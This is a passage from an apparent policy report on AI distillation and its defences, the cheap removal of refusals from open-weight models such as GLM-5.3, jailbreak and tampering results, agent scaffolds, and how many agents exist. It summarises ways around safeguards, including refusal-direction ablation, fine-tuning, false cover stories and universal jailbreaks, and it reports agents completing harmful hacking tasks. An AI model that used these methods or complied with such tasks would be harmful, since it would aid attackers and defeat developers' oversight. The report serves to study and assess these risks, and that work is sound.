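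Newer defences have closed many of these gaps. Anthropic's "preserved thinking" prevents customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation and then questioning the model about its reasoning. OpenAI has a similar rule, and also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

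Even a cut that large may leave enough to train on. If it applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. If each agent's record took 50 exchanges, that would be at least 30,000 records, six times as many as *SWE-smith* used. But the remaining data would probably be worse, because much of it would lack the full reasoning. In Anthropic's experiment, students that saw only summaries of the reasoning were still very capable, but they failed on 28.2 percent of the problems instead of 19.6 percent.

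Providers could make even visible text less useful for training by altering it. Ma and colleagues propose rewriting the reasoning before the customer sees it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) makes the teacher favour words that would mislead a student. In laboratory tests on two sets of mathematics problems, students learned significantly less from this text than from ordinary output, even though the teacher was just as accurate. A distiller who noticed the change could keep only the answers that pass a check, or buy from another provider.

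The defences also create problems for honest customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, and that some developers had to update their software. O'Shei objects that people who run agents need to see the reasoning, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. 许 reports that Anthropic also gave up revenue from trillions of tokens. A company that doesn't give up this revenue will attract the distillers its competitors turn away, as Z.ai's switch from Fable shows.

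None of this affects open-weight teachers. Once a Chinese developer has published a strong model, a small group can distil it without an account. American safeguards can at most delay the release of such a model or make it weaker.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by an American think tank worried about the practice, accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from China's own progress.

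In Anthropic's experiment, access to the full reasoning raised the students' score from 71.8 to 80.4 percent. Anthropic's best published models took about six months to make a similar gain, from 72.5 percent for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 80.9 percent for Opus 4.5 that November. Access to the full reasoning was therefore roughly equivalent to half a year of progress on this one benchmark at the 2025 rate. The effect on the actual lag is probably smaller, because a developer without the full reasoning could recover some of the loss with more reinforcement learning.

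ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a possible comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is also absent from Anthropic's September list. But it is much richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, so simply comparing their models would mix the effects of distillation and money.

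Comparing changes over time would be fairer. Suppose that after the new defences, the accused companies' average lag grew from five months to eight, while ByteDance's grew from six to seven. The two-month difference between those increases would be an estimate of how much the lost data had helped the accused companies. The end of 2026 would be too early for this comparison, because Anthropic did not apply preserved thinking to every account until Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and models trained since then have not yet appeared.

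A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers would give three teams the same base model and the same number of chips. The first team would use no teacher, the second only open-weight teachers, and the third both open-weight teachers and a closed one. Researchers would then test the three students on long, private tasks and find the date when the best closed models first reached each student's level. The gap between the second and third students' dates would show how many months a closed teacher saves a developer that can already learn from open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have trained students on their own models' reasoning, so they could run the other two versions and publish all three results.

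## How cheaply safety training is removed from open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed most of the refusals from GLM-5.3 for about $4,400. People can also download models that others have already altered this way.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

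Safety training mainly changes what a model does with the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Suppose a model asked for a program that steals passwords begins a refusal 98 percent of the time and an answer the other 2 percent. The programming skill it needs to answer is still in its weights. Anyone who has the weights only needs to reverse those percentages, which takes far less training than teaching a model to program.

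Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each one, a single pattern of activity behind refusals on many different subjects. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability.

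Earlier experiments had shown that removing safety training takes little effort. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 2 percent to almost 90 percent. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its own use may unintentionally make it less safe.

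The same year, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from a much larger model, as they reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With one graphics chip and less than $200, they cut its refusals to about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests. In *Badllama 3*, published in 2024, Dmitrii Volkov described doing the same to Llama 3 70B in half an hour on a single chip.

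### What removal costs now

GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many parameters as those Llama models, so it costs more to alter. Vonk reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 chip-hours, and that Anthropic thinks an experienced team would need about 600, or $1,200. Even 2,200 hours is less than a thousandth of the chip time DeepSeek reported for training V3, a model of similar size. The alteration cut refusals of clearly harmful requests from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent.

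Most people who want an altered model don't have to pay even this much, because one person can do the work and share the result. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The count does not show how many people use these models, and many of them may be small models or near-copies of one another.

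### Safeguards that nobody had to remove

Evaluators could often get recent open models to do offensive cyber work without altering the models. AISI wrote that its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a program functioned without its source code, but it complied after a few more attempts.

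CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests related to hacking, all with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past safeguards. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

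Other evaluators had similar results. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. It also refused no biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. This difference may be partly due to filters that Anthropic runs alongside the model, not just better safety training.

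CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2 refuses when a request is plainly malicious but not when the same kind of work looks like a technical task. Safety training on conversations may also carry over poorly to agents. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), Lermen, Mateusz Dziemian and Govind Pimpale found that unaltered Llama 3.1 models carried out most of the harmful tasks they were given as agents, although the same models refused to give advice on doing them in a chat.

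According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training changes the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

Fasano and colleagues then tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up. In a simulated environment, the model refused when they asked it outright to attack a critical system. Vonk gives the results for three ways around this, each tried 50 times:

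| Method | Share of attempts in which GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|
| A false cover story | 64 percent |
| A technique that requires control over how the model runs | 92 percent |
| Altered weights | 100 percent |

Claude refused when the researchers told it the same cover story. Customers can't use the other two methods on Claude, because Anthropic controls the weights and how the model runs. Fifty successes in 50 attempts do not prove that the altered model would always comply, since a model that refused 5 percent of the time would still have about an 8 percent chance of complying all 50 times.

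### Whether an altered model is a worse agent

Removing safety training does not seem to make a model noticeably less knowledgeable. Lermen and his co-authors found that Llama 2 kept its performance on two general tests, and Anthropic found no drop in GLM-5.3's performance on science questions. But these tests consist of short questions, while an agent has to complete many steps without a serious mistake.

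A small loss of reliability could matter more for an agent. If altering a model raised its failure rate from 1 to 1.2 percent of steps, the change would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but the model's chance of completing a 69-step task would fall from 50 to 43 percent (0.988^69). This would inconvenience an attacker but not stop them, because they could try again.

The little direct evidence available suggests that agents remain competent after their safety training is removed. The altered version of Llama 3.1 70B could complete harmful tasks such as preparing phishing attacks, though the study was small and the tasks were short. CAISI did not test altered versions of GLM-5.2. Evaluators could settle the question by running the original and altered versions of a model on the same long simulated attack, with the same budget, and comparing how far each gets.

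Removing safety training can also make an agent more useful to a criminal, because the agent no longer stops partway through a job to refuse. Removal may leave other protections in place, such as resistance to hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. If this resistance survives the removal of safety training, it will protect a criminal's agent as well as an honest company's.

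### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. But this is not a large amount of training in absolute terms. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is six operations per parameter per token:

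6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

One H100 could do that in less than a day. A determined attacker could afford to go further, although collecting accurate text might be harder than paying for the chips. A larger model would also take more computation to retrain.

In the same study, filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in their prompt, as it would be if a search tool had retrieved it. This seriously limits filtering as a safeguard for agents, since most of them can search the web or open files. Filtering therefore works best against dangers that depend on hard-to-find knowledge.

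Filtering pretraining data is much less suitable for preventing hacking. A model that can find and fix flaws in software already has much of the skill it needs to exploit them, as Z.ai discovered with GLM-5.3. Removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove a good deal of ordinary programming. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so this method can't make existing models safer.

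### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to practise for the attack. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone trying to remove the safeguards, then adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. The aim is to find weights w that minimise:

L_use(w) + λ × average of L_safe(A(w))

L_use measures how badly the model does ordinary work. A(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A, and L_safe measures how harmful the model's behaviour is after that attack. The developer averages L_safe over all the simulated attacks and chooses λ to set how much safety matters compared with usefulness.

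The weakness is that a real attacker can use an attack that wasn't in the simulation. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat the defences, and warned that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies why such defences erode when an attacker continues training.

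Researchers have also struggled to compare defences, because each study used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. These include harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards by accident. A shared test makes it harder for developers to choose only the attacks their model withstands, but a model that passes could still be vulnerable to an attack nobody has thought of.

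The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, concludes that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes people can make to a model, including distilling it and merging it with other models.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can't prevent these changes, but before they release a model, they can try to find out how dangerous an altered version would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and another to solve hacking challenges as an agent.

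Both versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classed as high risk in either field. gpt-oss might have had slightly greater biological capabilities than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the model.

This is a much better test than checking how often a model refuses, because an attacker can remove the refusals. OpenAI also has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so few of them could have done better at the time. But the result holds only for the methods known when the researchers ran the test. Someone could later improve the same weights with a new training method or a better scaffold, and OpenAI could not take the model back.

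Comparing each new model only with the open models already available can also let danger build up over many releases. If every release is 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous open model before it, no single step looks large, but after ten releases the danger has grown by 63 percent (1.05^10). Developers would need to set a fixed limit as well as compare models. They would also need to run the tests, and The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

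### Filters outside the model

Developers and hosting companies can also run a separate program that checks requests and answers. In the summer of 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against plain-language rules. Tools like this let a hospital or a bank use an open model without relying entirely on its safety training.

A hostile operator can leave the filter off, so it is useful against them only if someone else controls it, such as a hosting company that screens everything its customers send to a model. A customer who rents the chips and installs the model themselves would avoid that check too.

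### Closed models are misused too

People also get past the safeguards on closed models. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to alter GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for $0.20. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided, including when the model was working as an agent.

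A closed model has the advantage that its developer can still change its safeguards after release. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, and such an update applies to every customer at once. However, a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked. The developer can also watch for misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Bans have limits, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed, but AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these options.

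### Who is responsible for an altered model

Several parties may handle an open-weight model before it causes harm. A company in Beijing might publish it, a programmer in another country might remove its safeguards, a website might host the modified version, and a criminal might run it on rented chips. A law that requires developers to train their models to refuse harmful requests applies only to the company. If the company has complied, punishing it will not restore the safeguards that the programmer removed.

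In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested treating someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that computation, so a person who does it would not count as a provider under this test. The threshold makes more sense for companies that substantially rebuild a model. In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

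Enforcers could put duties on the later holders instead. They could make it an offence to distribute an altered version of a model that has dangerous abilities, and require websites to remove such versions, though people could still share copies privately. Enforcers could also require companies that host models or rent out chips to check for altered versions and signs of misuse. These checks would be most practical for models as large as GLM-5.3, because people can run smaller ones at home.

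## Agent software, and the skill and computing power that small groups lack

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model still needs a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. Good scaffolds are now free, so small groups are more likely to lack the expertise to check an agent's work, or the money to run many agents at once.

### How a scaffold works

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges the wrong sales tax. The scaffold sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as searching files and running commands. The model replies with a request to search the shop's code for "tax". The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The model then replies with a request to open one of the files. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the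 scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model remembers nothing between calls, so it has to read the record again at every step. If the opening instructions are s tokens long and each step adds r tokens, the number of tokens the model reads over n steps is:

n × s + r × n(n − 1)/2

With s at 5,000 and r at 1,000, a job of 100 steps takes about 5.5 million tokens and a job of 200 steps takes about 21 million. Real agents use similar amounts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, had DeepSeek V4-Pro write programs that behave like existing ones. With a very simple scaffold, it averaged 142 steps per program, reading about 10 million tokens and writing only 91,000.

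A scaffold can keep the record short by saving long outputs to files and summarising earlier steps, but the summary may leave out something the model needs later. When Hu and colleagues added this kind of compression, two models read 54 and 77 percent fewer tokens, and their scores fell by 4 to 5 percentage points.

Many scaffolds also use sub-agents, separate runs of a model that each start with an empty record and a narrower job. Sub-agents designed for the task, such as one that compared the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised scores by 4 to 6 points, while those with general roles, such as "architecture design", lowered them.

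A scaffold can also check the model's claims. Provos's *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes one that looks for security flaws. The model reads the code and suggests a flaw, and the scaffold accepts it only if a test program can trigger it.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, one of the first widely used scaffolds, in March 2023. It was free, but users had to install it in a programming environment and pay OpenAI for access to GPT-4. At GPT-4's price of $30 per million input tokens, a run of 100 million tokens would have cost at least $3,000. AutoGPT often repeated a subtask endlessly because it had lost track of what it had done. One user gave it the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT, which reportedly researched nuclear weapons and tweeted disparaging remarks about people.

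Coding agents were the first to become useful on a large scale. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, and OpenAI published the software for its coding agent, Codex, under a licence that lets anyone modify it. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, of whom 90 percent used coding agents at work at least once a week in mid-2026. Claude Code was the most popular, at 39 percent. OpenCode, a free alternative that works with many companies' models, had 7 percent. Amplifying's *OpenCode* puts the number of developers using the tool in June at 7.5 million.

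OpenClaw brought agents to people who don't write software. It runs on the user's own device and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, about 388,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users had made 81,000 copies to modify, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Bookmarks show interest rather than use, and interest has since levelled off. Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) counted fewer than 5,000 new bookmarks in the two months to mid-November. But the maintainers accepted more than 31,000 changes to the software in the same period.

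### How much a scaffold adds to a weaker model

A scaffold can make a weak model much more useful. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) gave models very long documents and programs to reason about, first directly and then through several scaffolds. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | No scaffold | Best scaffold for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5 | 42.5 |
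| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 68 |

The right scaffold cut the gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol from about 50 points to about 25. But the researchers chose each model's scaffold after seeing the results, and a user who chose badly could do worse than with no scaffold. On one task, the OpenCode scaffold cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 44 percent to zero. On another, a simple scaffold got every answer right for $0.58, while a more elaborate one got 92 percent right for $7.23.

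Weaker models do not always gain more from a better scaffold. Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode with the simple scaffold on ten open-weight models. When the models had to repair a known fault, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest, but the weakest DeepSeek model hardly benefited, apparently because it could not use the extra tools. When they had to build a whole program, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. A general agent's work is closer to building a whole program, so a good scaffold is unlikely to make up for a weak model in such an agent.

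*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on very small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and could not determine whether a scaffold's effect grows or shrinks with model size.

Large companies have only a small advantage in scaffolds. Hu and colleagues built a lightweight scaffold that raised Qwen3.7-Max's score on the program-building test from 42.9 to 50.3 percent, while Claude Code raised it to 52.3 percent. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) estimates that companies' private scaffolds add 2 to 4 percent to the scores of recent Claude and Gemini models. Upgrading the model within the same scaffold has added more than 20 points.

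AI can also help design scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini that raised its average accuracy from 49 percent to about 76 percent. With the best of these scaffolds, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four tests.

### The skill to check an agent's work

Bug-finding tests show what a small group may still lack. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker run programs remotely. A week later, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE found the same flaw with a much smaller OpenAI model, a published scaffold and less than $100. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar then had two open-weight models, both small enough to run at home, search about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run found it.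 The scaffold also passed along so many false reports that the real flaw was hard to spot.

Both later searches were easier than the original discovery because the people running them knew the flaw existed. Someone looking for unknown flaws would have to sort through the reports without knowing whether any were real. An expert could do this or redesign the scaffold to test each report, but a beginner might give up or act on a false one.

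Stronger open models reduce this need for expertise. According to PentesterLab (2026), a team called Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server. Winfunc is now removing parts of its scaffold because current models can do more of the reasoning without detailed instructions. But its members are security specialists, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

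OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted some first-time contributions from people with no background in software, who had an agent write the code and then finished it with a maintainer's help. One maintainer, Josh Lehman, told GitHub that agents can do almost anything, "but you still have to know what to ask them to do."

### How many agents each budget could run

AISI has published costs for long agent runs on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. At the prices that developers advertised in July 2026, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The average cost was below a dollar per million tokens because developers charge little for text that the model has just read. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

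Price differences were also large on shorter hacking tasks. On tasks where both models always succeeded, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

These prices give a rough idea of how many agents different builders could keep running. Assume that an agent uses 100 million tokens a day, which is about one step a minute at the rate DeepSeek V4-Pro used tokens in the program-building test. If a run costs c dollars and the yearly budget is B, the number of agents is:

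N = B / (365 × c)

Assume also that a hobbyist spends $3,000 a year on agents, a mid-sized firm $1 million and a state $1 billion:

| Builder | Claude Opus | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Mid-sized firm | 32 | 60 | 2,300 |
| State | 32,000 | 60,000 | 2.3 million |

The hobbyist could run a GLM-5.2 agent for about 65 days a year, or seven DeepSeek agents all year. If each agent used ten times as many tokens, because it worked faster or had many sub-agents, every figure would fall to a tenth, and the hobbyist could not run even one DeepSeek agent all year.

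The state's largest figure, 2.3 million agents, is probably unrealistic because they would use 230 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes just over 40 trillion a day. To process nearly six times as much, a state would have to build data centres or outbid other customers, and its price per token would rise. The 60,000 GLM-5.2 agents would need only 6 trillion tokens a day.

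Running more agents does not make up for a model that can't do the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than closed models from the previous year, so if a hobbyist ran seven copies of it, all of them might get stuck.

### Running a large model without a hosting company

The hobbyist in this calculation buys tokens from a company that could notice misuse and close the account. Running the model on rented chips avoids this supervision but costs much more. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for GLM-5.3 compressed to 377 gigabytes and for the records of several agents. The model would not fit at one byte per parameter. Renting the eight chips at $2 an hour each, the rate implied by Anthropic's costs for altering GLM-5.3, comes to $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year.

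GLM-5.2 is about the same size, and its developer charges $46 for the tokens one agent uses in a day. Renting chips therefore saves money only for someone who keeps at least nine agents busy, which a firm or a criminal gang could do but few hobbyists could. The chip rental company might also check its customers, and a builder who wanted to avoid that check too would have to buy the machine. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost about $250,000.

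A home computer would need at least twelve of the best consumer graphics cards to hold GLM-5.3, and memory became harder to buy in 2026. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, and it expects personal computer shipments to fall by about 14 percent this year. Large companies can secure supplies in advance, but hobbyists have to pay shop prices. The shortage also raises the price of data-centre chips, since fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones, as Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025. The shortage could ease as manufacturers expand, so it may only delay the spread of private agents.

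### Training without one large site

Builders who want to train a new model could try pooling their computers. In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly combines its changes with the other sites' changes. This used to require very fast connections within one data centre. Newer algorithms often need up to 500 times less synchronisation, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. The volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, combined their changes only once every 38 minutes.

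Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from training in which one company links several of its own data centres. Linking data centres this way mostly helps companies that already have plenty of chips. Community projects had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and one aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. The community projects' models scored lower than others of the same size, but the projects were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

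Volunteers can pool a lot of computing power. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and could perform more than 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take about 35 days. But training a language model is very different from simulating proteins, and if the network achieved only 1 percent of its peak speed, training would take more than nine years. The usual method also requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out home computers for the largest models. In 2025, researchers did not know whether methods that split a model between machines could also work over slow connections.

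Pooling is more practical for the later stages of training, which can need less communication. A group could start from a downloaded model and improve it together. Someone could also use the same algorithms to divide a training run among several cloud providers and stay below a legal threshold at each. The providers might detect this from the data passing between their sites, but only if they shared information.

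### Whether ability or scale is the limit

For tasks that open models already do reliably, small groups are now limited mainly by scale. A hobbyist can afford a few agents, but not the thousands that a firm or state could use to attack many targets or defend many systems at once. For long, difficult tasks, small groups are still limited by the model's ability and their own. Almost anyone can afford a run of The Last Ones on GLM-5.2, but spending more would not necessarily get the model past the step where it stalls, and a person without training might not know how to help.

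An experiment could test whether a lack of skill still holds small groups back. Researchers would give novices and experts the same open model, free scaffold and budget, and the same long private tasks. If the novices succeeded about as often as the experts, lack of skill would no longer be a limit. If both groups also did as well as experts using the best closed model, the open model's ability would no longer be a limit either.

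The limit on scale will last longer, because a state can always outspend a hobbyist, but it would stop mattering for any attack that a few agents could carry out. Hobbyists would no longer depend on hosting companies once a computer costing a few thousand dollars could run a model that finished The Last Ones in most attempts. A volunteer network publishing a model only a few months behind companies' best open-weight models would be a sign that the limit on training was ending.

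## How many AI agents exist and who runs them

Published figures for the number of AI agents range from 30 to almost two billion, mainly because researchers count different things, including products, installed copies, running agents, and the people and organisations that operate them.

Suppose an accounting firm gives 200 employees the same coding agent. During the day, each employee keeps three sessions open, and each session uses four sub-agents. The firm is one operator with one product and 200 installations, but it has 600 sessions running, or 3,000 agents if sub-agents count, and at midnight it may have none. A regulator setting safety standards needs to know the number of products, while police looking for the people behind rogue agents need to know the number of operators.

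### How many agents the world's chips could run

The figure of almost two billion comes from Epoch AI's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026), which estimates how many agents could run, not how many do. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the method. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply, so Epoch used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. It converted that total into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300s and multiplied it by the number of agents each GB300 could run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model.

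These chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using the strongest models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks, so 170 million agents would match the hours of roughly 700 million full-time workers. The agents would not necessarily do the same work. An earlier Epoch AI essay on "digital workers" treated how far AI is from replacing people as a separate question.

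The upper figure of about 1.9 billion agents assumes that the same chips run only DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker model that needs much less computing power than the strongest ones. Because DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly in AISI's simulated network attack, this figure is a poor guide to how many agents could finish difficult tasks.

Both figures also assume that every chip runs agents all the time and that none is used for training, research or ordinary chatbots. In a separate calculation, Li and Bye suppose that only 20 percent of the computing power serves paying customers. If the same share applied to the agents running the strongest models, 6 to 34 million of them would serve paying customers. Li and Bye calculate that selling this fifth of the computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the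 end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would have to fall a long way, or demand would have to grow much faster than revenue has, for customers to use all of those agents.

For now, AI use seems to be limited by the supply of chips rather than by a lack of customers. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold, so a count of chips alone would understate the growth.

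### How many agents are running

The companies that serve models could count active agents from their own records, but outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now generate most of the traffic on commercial AI systems, and that OpenAI's enterprise revenue from agents overtook its revenue from ChatGPT in April 2026. This shows that agents account for a large share of AI use, but not how many agents there are.

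The hosting company Fireworks processes 40 trillion tokens a day, enough for roughly 400,000 agents if each uses 100 million tokens a day, or four million if each uses a tenth as much. Some of the tokens must come from chatbots and other services, which would lower both estimates.

### Catalogues of products

The first edition of the AI Agent Index, a list of individual agent products, covered 67 systems. Fewer than a fifth had a formal safety policy, and fewer than a tenth had published results from outside safety tests. Researchers gathered the data between August 2024 and January 2025 from web searches, academic literature and benchmark leaderboards, according to the index's *Further Details*.

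Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covered fewer systems in more depth. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30, using three sets of criteria:

1. Agency. The agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions.
2. Impact. It needed at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 GitHub bookmarks, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain AI industry or safety schemes.
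3. Practicality. The public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills.

The drop from 67 systems to 30 reflects these stricter criteria. Developers were actually releasing agents faster than before.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while Moonshot and Manus each provided information in only one. The researchers relied on public information, and only 23 percent of the companies responded to them, so a company with missing items may still have done safety testing.

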